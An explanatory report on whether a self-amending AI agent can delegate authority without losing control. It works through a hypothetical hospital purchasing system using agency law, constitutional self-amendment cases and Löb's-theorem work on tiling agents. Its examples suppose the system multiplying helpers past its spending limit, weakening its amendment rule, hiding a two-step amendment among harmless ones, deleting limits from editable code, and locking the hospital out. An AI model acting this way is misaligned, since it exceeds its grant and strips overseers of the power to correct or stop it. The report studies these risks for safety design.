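# Can a self-modifying AI system hand part of its authority to others without losing control of itself?

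## Authority, delegation and self-amendment: the terms and a running example

Delegation means giving another agent permission to use part of one's own authority. Self-amendment means changing one's own rules by a procedure that those rules provide. Governments and companies have done both for centuries. Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed whether a power can lawfully change the rules that constitute it, and whether authority given to others stays under the giver's control. Both questions now arise for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The definition covers agents that other agents create, including copies.

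The question became practical in 2026 because agents can now, in limited ways, change themselves and appoint helpers. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model edited its own weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. However, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the evidence covers one model family and maths tasks, and has not been independently replicated. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes other agents that keep procedures from past jobs and reuse them on later ones. Coordinating agents also pass parts of their work to sub-agents.

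### Authority and capability

A system's authority is what it has permission to do on someone's behalf. Its capability is what it is able to do, with or without permission. A clerk who knows the password to a hospital's bank account is capable of emptying it but has no authority to do so.

A software update can change an agent's capability without changing its authority, or the reverse. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides what this report calls capability into competence (what the agent can infer or plan) and affordance (the actions its surrounding software makes available, such as a tool for deleting files). It defines authority as the effects that the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. An update that makes an agent better at planning, for example, increases its competence without giving it new authority.

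Permission in the software is still weaker than permission from a person. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who answers for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises American agency law, which defines authority in terms of the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has made known to it, that the principal wishes the act. This test does not depend on the agent's skill.

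### Delegation and its limits

A delegate is an agent that acts under authority received from another. Giving an agent part of a job does not by itself make it a delegate. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), the delegator must also assign authority and responsibility, so that somebody is accountable for the outcome.

Sub-delegation is delegation by someone whose own authority was delegated, and it usually needs separate permission. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if authorised to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Likewise, the *Corporate Governance Manual* (2026) of Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust, which runs an English children's hospital, bars a committee from passing its executive powers to a sub-committee unless the board has expressly authorised it.

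Delegators can limit a grant in several ways. Attenuation is the requirement that a delegate never receive more authority than its delegator has. A ceiling is an upper limit on an agent's authority that the agent cannot raise. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for encoding such grants in access-control software, adds conditions, such as letting an email agent read a mailbox only from inside the company network. It also adds a maximum length for the chain of delegates and a requirement that several people approve the grant together.

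Revocation means taking back authority from a delegate and from anyone the delegate passed it to. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate people's online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of the right to delegate. It argues that a delegation that cannot be revoked starts to resemble a transfer of the account.

### Changing oneself and appointing another

A successor is the version of a system that results from changing or replacing it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* notes that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor without significant human involvement. Today's successors are mostly edited versions of existing systems, with new code, new memory or altered weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), for example, a language model writes a change to its own weights and the changed model then writes the next change.

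A system that rewrites itself and one that appoints a helper are both deciding what will act next in their name, although the appointing system stays in place and the rewritten one does not. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats both as "robust delegation" and compares the problem to royal succession. To such an agent, its future self is one more part of the environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is essentially the same task as keeping its own goals constant.

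*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses logic to draw the same comparison. It models self-modification as one agent seeking general permission to leave actions to a second agent. This permission covers much more than a single action. A manager can read an order for syringes before signing it, but when she appoints a new buyer, she accepts orders that nobody has written yet. A system that rewrites itself similarly accepts actions that have not been chosen yet.

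A system that rewrites itself differs from one that appoints a helper in ways that matter for control. An appointer can watch, correct and dismiss its helper. After a rewrite, the earlier version has stopped running, so nobody can fill the appointer's role unless someone kept a copy and has the power to restore it. A new helper also receives a new grant of authority, whereas a rewritten system keeps the grant given to its earlier version. Zhang and Zhang's paper centers on when such a grant should survive a rewrite.

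### The hospital's purchasing system

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to buy its supplies, under a charter with four rules:

1. The system may spend up to 100,000 dollars a month.
2. It may appoint helpers within that limit.
3. It may rewrite its own code.
4. Any of these four rules may change after a written proposal, a wait of thirty days and a decision to adopt.

The charter comes in two versions, which differ only in who decides under Rule 4. Under the solo charter, the system writes the proposal, waits and decides alone, while under the board charter, the hospital's board must approve.

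Rule 4 is an amendment rule, which sets how the other rules may change. In this charter it also applies to itself. Whoever decides under it has sovereignty, the final say over the rules, including who may change them. The controller is the person, body or system that holds this final say and answers for what others do under it. The board both decides and answers under the board charter. Under the solo charter, the system decides but the hospital still answers, since suppliers would send their unpaid invoices to the hospital.

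Alder Hey's manual has similar parts. The chief executive handles leases with an annual rent below £100,000, and the board handles larger ones. The chief executive may take back any power he or she has delegated. The board can change its standing orders only after notice of a motion, with the approval of at least two-thirds of its members, and never in conflict with a statute. Since that amendment rule is one of the standing orders, two-thirds of the board could apparently vote to lower the two-thirds requirement, but they could not change the statute. The purchasing system's charter has no such external limit on amendments unless somebody adds one.

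### Four ways to lose control

*Total authority grows.* The system appoints ten helpers and allows each to spend 50,000 dollars a month. Each helper has less authority than the system, so each appointment satisfies attenuation, yet together the helpers may spend 500,000 dollars. If each of them appoints ten more on the same terms, there are 110 helpers who may spend 5.5 million dollars a month. The hospital no doubt meant Rule 2 to make all the helpers share one limit of 100,000 dollars. Enforcing that shared limit requires a ledger, a running account of the authority all the helpers hold together, because a check that compares each helper only with its appointer does not measure the total.

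*Nobody can recall the authority.* This can happen even when the sums are small. A helper with 5,000 dollars a month passes 1,000 of it to a delivery company's agent, and the hospital then withdraws the purchasing system's permission to buy. If the withdrawal doesn't extend to the helper and the delivery company's agent, both can keep placing orders because their credentials still work. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Even then, the agent may retain "apparent authority", the power to bind the principal in dealings with a third party who still reasonably believes the agent is authorised. A supplier who hasn't heard about the revocation could therefore hold the hospital to a purchase.

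*The amendment rule changes.* Under the solo charter, the system could propose to drop the thirty-day wait, observe it one last time, and then change any rule immediately. Under the board charter, the change would probably look more harmless. The system proposes that "technical" amendments no longer need approval, the board agrees in order to save time, and the system then decides which amendments are technical. The spending limit is still 100,000 dollars after the vote, but the board can no longer be sure it will stay there.

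The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a close parallel in software, called hyperagents. Earlier self-improving programs used a fixed improvement mechanism written by people. In a hyperagent, that mechanism is part of the same editable code as everything else, and it can rewrite itself.

*The changed system no longer holds the commitments for which the hospital trusted it.* Suppose the hospital chose the system because it kept the wards supplied and used only vetted suppliers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes two changes that a system can make to itself, and either could remove the reasons for that choice. The system can change its future policy, which is how it acts. For example, its new code might skip vetting because vetting is slow. It can also change its future utility function,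 which is the measure it uses to rank outcomes. The new code might then score dollars saved instead of wards supplied, so that cancelling an order for saline counts as a success. In both cases, spending stays under the limit, no helper has too much authority, and all four rules are unchanged.

The board charter guards against only one of the four losses, because the board votes only on amendments and only the change to the amendment rule is an amendment. The system appoints helpers under Rule 2 and rewrites its code under Rule 3, so the other three losses can occur without a board vote. Worse, if the spending limit exists only as a line in the system's own code, permission to rewrite the code also lets the system remove the limit, whatever Rule 1 says. According to The Rio Times, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* calls for a stricter rule than the charter's, requiring a person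 to approve every self-made model.

### Whose control

"Control of itself" can mean the AI system's control over its own rules or its owner's control over the system, and one event can preserve the first while destroying the second. Suppose that the system, under the solo charter, follows Rule 4 and raises its spending limit to 200,000 dollars. It still controls its own rules, because it made the change itself and followed the procedure, but the hospital has lost control of the system's spending. Now suppose that the board, under the board charter, orders the system back to last year's code against the system's own assessment. In this case, the system loses control of its own rules while the hospital keeps control of the system.

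The owner's role can be divided further. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, which sets what it is entitled to do for someone, from ownership, the practical power to keep it running or stop it. A customer may hold the mandate while its vendor holds ownership. If an outside company runs the purchasing system on its own servers, the board can end the system's authority to buy, but only the outside company can switch the system off.

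Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown by those entitled to order them. A principal hierarchy is a ranked list of those whose instructions an AI system should follow, with how much it should trust each. At the hospital, the list might place the board above the purchasing manager, and the manager above the ward staff.

### Five views

Views differ on whether a system can amend itself and delegate authority while final authority stays stable. Some argue that nobody can hold fixed a power that may change its own rules, because the rule protecting it can be changed too. Others argue that an agent keeps control of itself by proving what a successor will do before creating it. A third view is that an owner can safely lend authority under a limit that the agent cannot change, however much the agent itself changes. Theorists of corrigibility want people to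 keep the final say and every successor to accept that. A fifth view is that delegation leaves the controller in charge in name only, because those who do the work make the real decisions.

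## The view that a power to change its own rules cannot be held fixed

Legal philosophers developed the sceptic's case while studying constitutions. Most written constitutions contain an amendment rule, and if no higher rule exists, the amendment rule can be changed only by its own procedure. Whoever can satisfy that procedure may be able to replace it with an easier one, and then remove whatever the old procedure protected. In a 1969 article in the journal *Mind*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised a deeper difficulty, arguing that an amendment rule that replaces itself ends in contradiction.

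### Ross's contradiction

The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, restates Ross's argument in a simple form that fits the hospital's Rule 4. Suppose that the purchasing system, under the solo charter, uses Rule 4 to drop the thirty-day wait. Ross would write the change as a deduction:

1. A change to the charter is valid if and only if the system proposes it in writing, waits thirty days and decides to adopt it. (This is the old Rule 4.)
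2. The system proposed the new Rule 4 in writing, waited thirty days and decided to adopt it.
3. Therefore the new Rule 4 is valid: a change to the charter is valid if and only if the system proposes it in writing and decides to adopt it.

A change that the system proposes and adopts in one afternoon is void under the old rule and valid under the new one, so the conclusion contradicts the first premise. Consistent premises never imply a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so Ross rejected the deduction. He also assumed that a legal change is valid only if the deduction behind it is valid. On that assumption, Rule 4 cannot replace itself with a rule that differs in substance. Since the charter contains no other way to change Rule 4, the rule can never change.

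According to Ross, his critics all relied mainly on the argument that the old and new rules never apply at the same time. The old rule governs until the change takes effect, and the new one governs afterwards. Suber answers on Ross's behalf that the new rule takes its authority from the old one, so both must appear in the deduction that transfers the authority, even if they never apply at the same time.

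That answer seems to depend on how one reads the old rule. The contradiction remains if the rule determines for all time which changes are valid, but not if it does so only while it is in force, because the one-afternoon change then falls outside it. Suber doesn't think that arguments from time succeed, but software works as if they did. The purchasing system checks the proposal against the old rule, overwrites that rule and checks later proposals against the new one, so it never has to apply both. Ross's contradiction would therefore not stop the system from changing Rule 4, even if it made the change legally void.

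Ross also objected that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself. For example, "this very statement is false" seems to refer to a statement, but asking which one only leads back to the same words. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning because it also refers to other clauses. Suber agrees with Hart on this point, and Rule 4 meets Hart's condition because it covers Rules 1 to 3 as well as itself.

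### A norm for naming successors

Legislatures do change amendment clauses, so Ross needed another source for a new clause's authority. According to Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Ross found it in an unwritten norm above the constitution that nobody can change. Under this norm, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause establishes until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely.

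Under Ross's norm, every amendment is the appointment of a successor. When a king names his heir under a law of succession, the heir's authority comes from that law, so the heir can reverse the king's decrees without contradiction. Amending Rule 4 would likewise appoint the new version as the old version's successor. The new rule does not contradict the norm, because the norm contains nothing about waiting periods.

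Suber objects that the only reason to believe in such a norm is that Ross's logic requires one. He also thinks Ross stopped arbitrarily at one level. If the norm could change, it would need a higher norm to authorise the change, and Ross avoids this by declaring that the norm can't change.

For a machine, though, an engineer could write the norm down. The hospital could install a small program that the purchasing system cannot edit and that starts whichever version the previous one named. This program would stay the same through any number of rewrites, but under the solo charter it would give the hospital almost no control. It determines which version runs next but not what that version may do, so it would start a version with no spending limit if the system named one. Under the board charter, the program would start only versions that the board had named, which protects the board as long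 as the board keeps that power.

### Hart's two kinds of sovereign

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked whether a sovereign can give its power away, and distinguished two ways a parliament could be legally all-powerful. A parliament with "continuing" omnipotence can pass any law at any time, but it cannot bind itself, because a law that bound later parliaments would leave them less than all-powerful. A parliament with "self-embracing" omnipotence can pass any law, including one that permanently limits its own power. It can do this only once, because afterwards it is no longer all-powerful. Hart compared the two parliaments to a god who can never reduce his own powers and a god who can destroy them.

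Hart argued that logic does not favour either kind. Which one a country has depends on the rule its courts in fact accept as the test of valid law. He thought Britain had clearly settled on continuing omnipotence, so Parliament could not protect any statute from repeal.

The hospital's Rule 4 does not specify which kind of power it grants, and the hospital could lose something either way. Under the solo charter, a system with continuing power cannot make a binding promise. It may add a sentence fixing the spending limit forever, but it can remove that sentence thirty days after a new proposal. A system with self-embracing power could make the promise permanent, but it could also permanently exempt its decisions from review. Under the board charter, a board with continuing power could let the system make "technical" amendments alone and cancel the arrangement at its next meeting, while a board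 with self-embracing power could make the arrangement irreversible.

Continuing power therefore looks safer for the board, but an example from Hart shows how little it may protect. He imagined a statute that set a minimum wage for engineers and required the Engineers' Union to confirm any later law that changed engineers' pay or this requirement itself. Parliament could still legislate on every subject, so a lawyer could argue that it had not bound itself, only changed the procedure for one subject. In practice, the union could block any such change for ever. Hart considered the validity of such a statute an open question that only a court could settle.

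The hospital's board might make a similar arrangement without noticing. Suppose it agrees that any change to the purchasing system's spending limit needs the system's approval, because the system detects when stocks are low. This gives the system a veto over its own limit, although on paper the board has only added a step to a procedure.

### Jackson v Attorney General

In 2005, British judges had to decide whether the House of Commons could use a limited power to loosen the limits on that power. Until 1911, a bill needed the consent of both the elected Commons and the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats. After the Lords rejected the 1909 budget, the government made them accept the Parliament Act 1911 by threatening to create enough new lords to outvote them. The Act allowed most bills to become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed them in three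 successive sessions over at least two years. It did not apply to any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years.

In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to change the procedure itself. The Parliament Act 1949, which the Lords had rejected, cut the three sessions to two and the two years to one. The Commons later used the shorter timetable to pass the Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting with dogs. Supporters of fox-hunting asked the courts to declare both Acts invalid. Their case reached the senior judges of the House of Lords, who were then the country's highest court.

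The fox-hunters mainly argued that in 1911 the full Parliament (Crown, Lords and Commons) had delegated a limited power to the Crown and Commons. On this view, a delegate cannot enlarge its own power unless the grant expressly allows it, and the 1911 Act contained no such permission. Constitutional lawyers including William Wade, O. Hood Phillips and Graham Zellick had made this argument for decades, according to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005). By the same reasoning, a helper at the hospital with permission to spend 5,000 dollars a month could not use that permission to raise its limit to 10,000.

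All fourteen judges who heard the case, across three courts, upheld the 1949 Act. In the House of Lords' *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), Lord Bingham denied that the 1911 Act had delegated anything. He reasoned that its purpose was to restrict the Lords, and that a bill that met its conditions became an "Act of Parliament", a term lawyers use only for primary legislation. The 1911 Act had therefore created a second way of making primary legislation. Its wording also covered "any" public bill apart from the stated exceptions. In April 1911, the Commons had voted down a proposal to exclude bills that modified the Act itself.

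The Court of Appeal had tried a compromise, under which the Commons could make modest changes to the procedure but not fundamental ones. Lord Bingham rejected it because he found no such distinction in the Act or its history. He also thought Parliament could not have meant the Speaker of the Commons, who certifies these bills, to judge which changes were modest.

Lord Bingham found no delegation, so his reasoning leaves the rule about delegates intact. A purchasing system under the board charter holds borrowed authority, and nothing in his opinion would let it raise its own limit. The solo charter is harder to classify. Its Rule 4 covers "any of these four rules" without exception, and "any" is the word Lord Bingham relied on. A court that read the rule as he read the 1911 Act might let the system drop the thirty-day wait. The hospital could reply that the Commons was already part of the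 sovereign Parliament before 1911, whereas the system had no authority until the hospital gave it some.

The judges disagreed about a further question that they did not need to decide. The 1911 Act barred the Commons from extending the life of a parliament without the Lords, and the question was whether the Commons could first use the Act to remove that restriction and then pass the extension. The Attorney General argued that it could, and Lord Bingham agreed, though he called the point academic. Lord Nicholls disagreed, according to the House of Lords Library. He thought that the ban on passing an extension in one step implied a ban on doing it in two, because otherwise the Commons could easily get around it. Lord Hope and Lord Carswell agreed with him, and Lord Rodger left the question open.

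An automatic check on amendments would most easily follow Lord Bingham's reading, by comparing each proposal with a list of forbidden changes. If the list did not forbid changes to itself, the check would pass a proposal to delete an item, and later pass the change that the item had forbidden. Lord Nicholls's reading requires somebody to consider what the two proposals achieve together. A system could make the connection harder to notice by separating them by a year and putting harmless amendments in between.

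### Acceptance instead of deduction

Ross's contradiction was not among the fox-hunters' five main arguments, although the 1949 Act did what he had thought logically impossible. Other legislatures had done the same many times. Suber counted 47 American states that had amended their constitutions' amendment clauses, and found no court that had struck down such a change for any reason.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. If every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws, and no legal system could have begun. The series must therefore end in something other than a law. Following Hart, Suber argues that it ends in acceptance, which consists of the people's willingness to live under a rule and the practice of the officials who apply it.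 Suber compares this to a contract, whose two parties can replace even a clause that forbids revocation because the clause got its force from their agreement and they now agree on something else.

Lord Hope relied on similar facts in the fox-hunting case. Governments of both main parties had used the 1949 timetable, and both Houses had later treated the resulting Acts as valid. He did not think a court could ignore this.

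For an AI system, the difficulty is deciding whose acceptance counts. In a country, a new rule needs the cooperation of many judges, officials and citizens, and any of them can refuse. Under the solo charter, only the purchasing system applies Rule 4. If its own acceptance is enough, a new rule becomes valid as soon as the system runs it, and the system would then have authority to do whatever it could do. Asking its helpers to agree might add little, since copies of one model would probably accept or refuse together.

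Acceptance by outsiders is a better test. If the system raises its limit to 200,000 dollars but the hospital's bank still refuses to pay out more than 100,000, the new limit has no effect on the hospital's money. The new limit works if the bank, the suppliers and the finance staff all accept it.

Even so, outsiders' acceptance is a weak safeguard. On Suber's account, people can accept rules they don't know or care about, so a board that never read the system's technical amendments might still have accepted them. Acceptance can also come after a power has been claimed. Hart observed that courts sometimes claim a new power and gain the authority for it only because everyone complies. A purchasing system that overspent but kept the wards unusually well supplied could gain authority in the same way.

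Suber's theory makes self-amendment lawful but gives no rule permanent protection. He argues that law can tolerate a paradox but not a rule that nobody may ever change. In that respect he agrees with the sceptics.

### Clauses that forbid amendment

Drafters who want a rule to last can declare it unamendable. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that affect its principle of human dignity. The hospital could add a fifth rule to its charter that forbids ever raising the spending limit above $100,000.

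Rule 5 would be open to the two-step manoeuvre that divided the judges in the fox-hunting case. One amendment repeals the prohibition, and a second changes what it protected. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004), a paper on how to overcome such clauses, calls this "double amendment". A drafter can close this gap by making Rule 5 also forbid changes to itself, as in Hart's example of a section that covers itself. Suber argues that even these clauses fail in the end, and that courts typically approve changes to them. If a clause depends on people accepting it, they can stop accepting it however it is worded.

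In a country, an unamendable clause also depends on judges who will refuse to apply an amendment that breaches it. The purchasing system's charter has no judge unless the hospital provides one. If Rule 5 were only a line in a file that the system can edit, it would be no safer than Rule 1, because the system could delete the line without proposing an amendment, which would remove the limit even though it broke the charter.

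The limit might survive because the system aims to keep it and creates only successors that will keep it too. To be certain that they will, the system would need to prove that their reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this difficult when the successors reason the same way as the system. Alternatively, the hospital could store the limit where the system cannot reach it, such as at the bank.

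A limit enforced by the bank can hold however often the system rewrites itself. But then the bank's refusal to pay protects the hospital, and the wording of Rule 5 adds nothing. The limit can still be changed, because somebody at the hospital can presumably instruct the bank to raise it, so the power to change it has moved from the system to that person.

### Roznai's limited power to amend

Yaniv Roznai, an Israeli constitutional scholar, argues that some limits on amendment exist even where no clause states them. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), he distinguishes the people's original power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which they delegate through the constitution to a legislature or another body. He sees the amending body as a kind of trustee. It may revise the constitution but may not destroy its basic principles, because it was never authorized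 to replace the constitution that gives it its power.

Courts have reached similar conclusions. In 1973, India's Supreme Court held that Parliament's power to amend the constitution did not include a power to alter its basic structure. According to the House of Lords Library, Lord Steyn suggested in the fox-hunting case that British judges might one day have to consider whether even a sovereign Parliament could abolish the courts' power to review what the government does.

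Roznai's theory applies the fox-hunters' argument about delegates to amending powers in general. It shares a problem that Lord Bingham saw in the Court of Appeal's compromise, which is that somebody has to decide which changes revise a constitution and which replace it. At the hospital, cutting the thirty-day wait to twenty-nine days would surely be a revision, and removing the board's approval would surely be a replacement. Reasonable people could disagree about cutting the wait to one day.

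The theory appeals to the hospital because it identifies a controller even under the solo charter. The system decides under Rule 4 only because the hospital adopted a charter that lets it. On Roznai's view, the system remains a delegate when it amends, so it may adjust the procedure but may not use it to shut the hospital out. Double amendment also fails, because the limit is inherent in the amending power rather than an item on a list that the system could delete.

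Enforcement still depends on somebody outside the system. When a legislature passes an amendment beyond its power, judges can refuse to apply it, and as a last resort the people can make a new constitution. The hospital has comparable options only while it can cancel the system's credentials, restore an earlier version or switch the system off. If the system has changed the passwords and locked everyone else out, the hospital may have the better legal argument and still be unable to stop the system's next order.

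## The view that an agent keeps itself by proving what its successors will do

Some computer scientists and logicians would build the safeguard into the agent itself. They hold that an agent may rewrite itself and appoint helpers freely if it first proves that whatever acts next will keep its commitments. If the purchasing system were committed to letting the hospital cancel its credentials, it would reject any rewrite that might prevent the hospital from doing so.

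In these models the agent has the final say, as under the solo charter. People choose its goals and axioms before it starts, and nobody has to approve its changes afterwards.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with one program that acts on the world and another that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms about the machine's hardware, its initial code, its environment and the cost of each action. A further axiom states its utility function. For each candidate rewrite, the machine looks for a proof of a "target theorem":

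u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the present code)

Here u is the utility that the machine can expect from that point on. If it finds a proof, it switches.

The right-hand side of the target theorem accounts for the chance that the present code, if kept, would go on searching and might find a larger improvement later. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, even if the improvement at hand is small. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent.

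The same reasoning lets the machine rewrite its own proof searcher, because the searcher is ordinary code that the axioms also describe. The machine might prove, for example, that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time the change takes. A new searcher that would approve bad rewrites later would lower the utility on the left-hand side of the target theorem, so the machine could not prove the theorem for it. One proof covers the present rewrite and all the later ones it makes possible. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only with one that is provably better according to the old one.

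This amendment rule is stricter than the charter's Rule 4. To drop the thirty-day wait, a Gödel machine would have to follow the procedure and also prove that the change leads to higher utility.

The guarantee depends heavily on what the utility function contains. If it counts wards supplied but ignores money, a proof that more money buys more supplies would justify removing the spending limit. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if repeating a simple action earns the most reward. The machine must also pass up any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber does not think this should worry anyone, because humans could not do much without a proof either.

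### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine cannot prove this itself, because, as Gödel showed in 1931, no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This limit becomes a practical problem when an agent has to approve another agent that reasons in the same way.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of formalising such agents.

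Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is a statement, written in T's own language, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T proves that "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. T can therefore prove the quoted statement only for those φ that it can prove anyway, even though the statement seems to express only confidence in T's proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot show that it is reliable about a statement unless it can already prove or disprove that statement.

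The theorem follows from Gödel's result. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "φ is false" to T. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, and therefore that adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. This means the enlarged system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

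Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use an agent with two parts to show how the theorem blocks self-modification. One part, which the agent does not fully trust, suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. The other checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

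Suppose that the purchasing system works this way and that its default is to repeat last month's order. It has no difficulty with a suggestion to buy cheaper gloves, because it can check the proof and buy them. Now suppose that the suggestion is to install a new version of the system, which has a cleverer suggesting part but the same default and the same axioms T. The system would reason as follows:

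1. The new code shows that the new version will always either repeat last month's order or place another order that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it repeats last month's order, it does no worse than the default.
3. If it places another order, a proof in T will exist that this order is at least as good. The system does not know which order or which proof, because the new version has not yet seen next month's stock figures.
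4. To conclude that the order really will be at least as good, the system must prove, for every possible order, that "if T proves this order is at least as good, then it is".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if T already proves that every possible order is at least as good as last month's, including one that cancels all the saline.
6. T does not prove that, assuming its axioms are true. The system therefore cannot approve the new version.

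An engineer who believes T's proofs can see that the new version is safe, but the system cannot reproduce the engineer's argument inside T.

The obstacle also affects the decision to change nothing, since an agent that leaves its code alone is in effect choosing an identical successor. Fallenstein and Soares find that this causes extra trouble for the Gödel machine, which must prove that switching to a rewrite is better than carrying on. If it carries on, it keeps using a proof checker that it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent checker could approve anything, including the best possible plan. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite would do better.

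The agent could avoid the problem by predicting and checking each of its successor's actions, but then it would gain little from having a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to establish trust without knowing exactly what its successor will do. *Vingean reflection*, an article on this kind of reasoning, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People could not predict its moves, but they could tell from how it searched through possible games that its moves were aimed at winning. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a further paper by Fallenstein and Soares, who worked there, on how an agent can reason reliably about much more intelligent future versions of itself.

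### Too little trust and too much

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of axiom systems that starts with T₀, the standard axioms of mathematics. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. If the purchasing system started at T₇ and rewrote itself every month, it would reach T₀ after seven months and couldn't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but they would still run out, and each version would have weaker axioms than the one before.

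The opposite approach gives the agent an axiom stating that proofs in its own system are reliable. By Löb's theorem, such a system proves everything, including falsehoods. Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when.

The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the purchasing system's goal is to get saline ordered, with no deadline. It reasons that if it does not order today, tomorrow it will either order the saline or have proved that the saline will get ordered anyway. It concludes that it can safely do nothing today, since the saline gets ordered in both cases. It reasons the same way every following day, so it never orders the saline.

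An agent limited to the standard axioms avoids this mistake because it cannot trust its future self enough to postpone the order. A fix has to give the agent enough trust to rewrite itself without causing it to procrastinate.

### Repairs that keep the proofs

Fallenstein and Soares's most promising repair uses an endless sequence of axiom systems, each of which proves that the next is reliable about a restricted class of statements, so the agent never runs out of successors it can approve. The class includes only statements that something holds at every step, where a computer could check each step. "In no month do we spend more than 100,000 dollars" qualifies, but "The saline will arrive eventually" does not, because no finite number of checks could show it to be false. Adding a deadline can turn such a promise into one the agent can rely on, as in "Every order arrives within three days."

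The repair also works for some agents that add up rewards over time, provided later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate the amounts. The paper still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief instead. Löb's theorem relies on the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. The paper describes agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs are consistent, but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic. This removes one obstacle to trusting a successor, but the agent still needs a reason to believe that the successor will keep its commitments.

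Löb's theorem matters less if the agent proves something about its successor's code that does not depend on the successor's reasoning. For example, the payment program might refuse any order that would take the month's total above 100,000 dollars. The system could prove this by examining the program, even if the new version reasoned badly. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

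The payment program must also survive later rewrites. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its source code. That would protect the spending limit, which would also bind the helpers if all their orders passed through the same program. It would be much harder to find a short program whose code guarantees that the system keeps the wards well supplied.

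### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also settle for confidence in its successor instead of certainty. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem, which applies to proofs, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But the procrastination paradox can still arise. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system, designed to avoid Löb's theorem, allowed almost the same mistake.

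*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a more successful approach. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives more proofs and computes for longer. It can trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it now assigns the statement at least 95%, even if it would otherwise have assigned a low probability.

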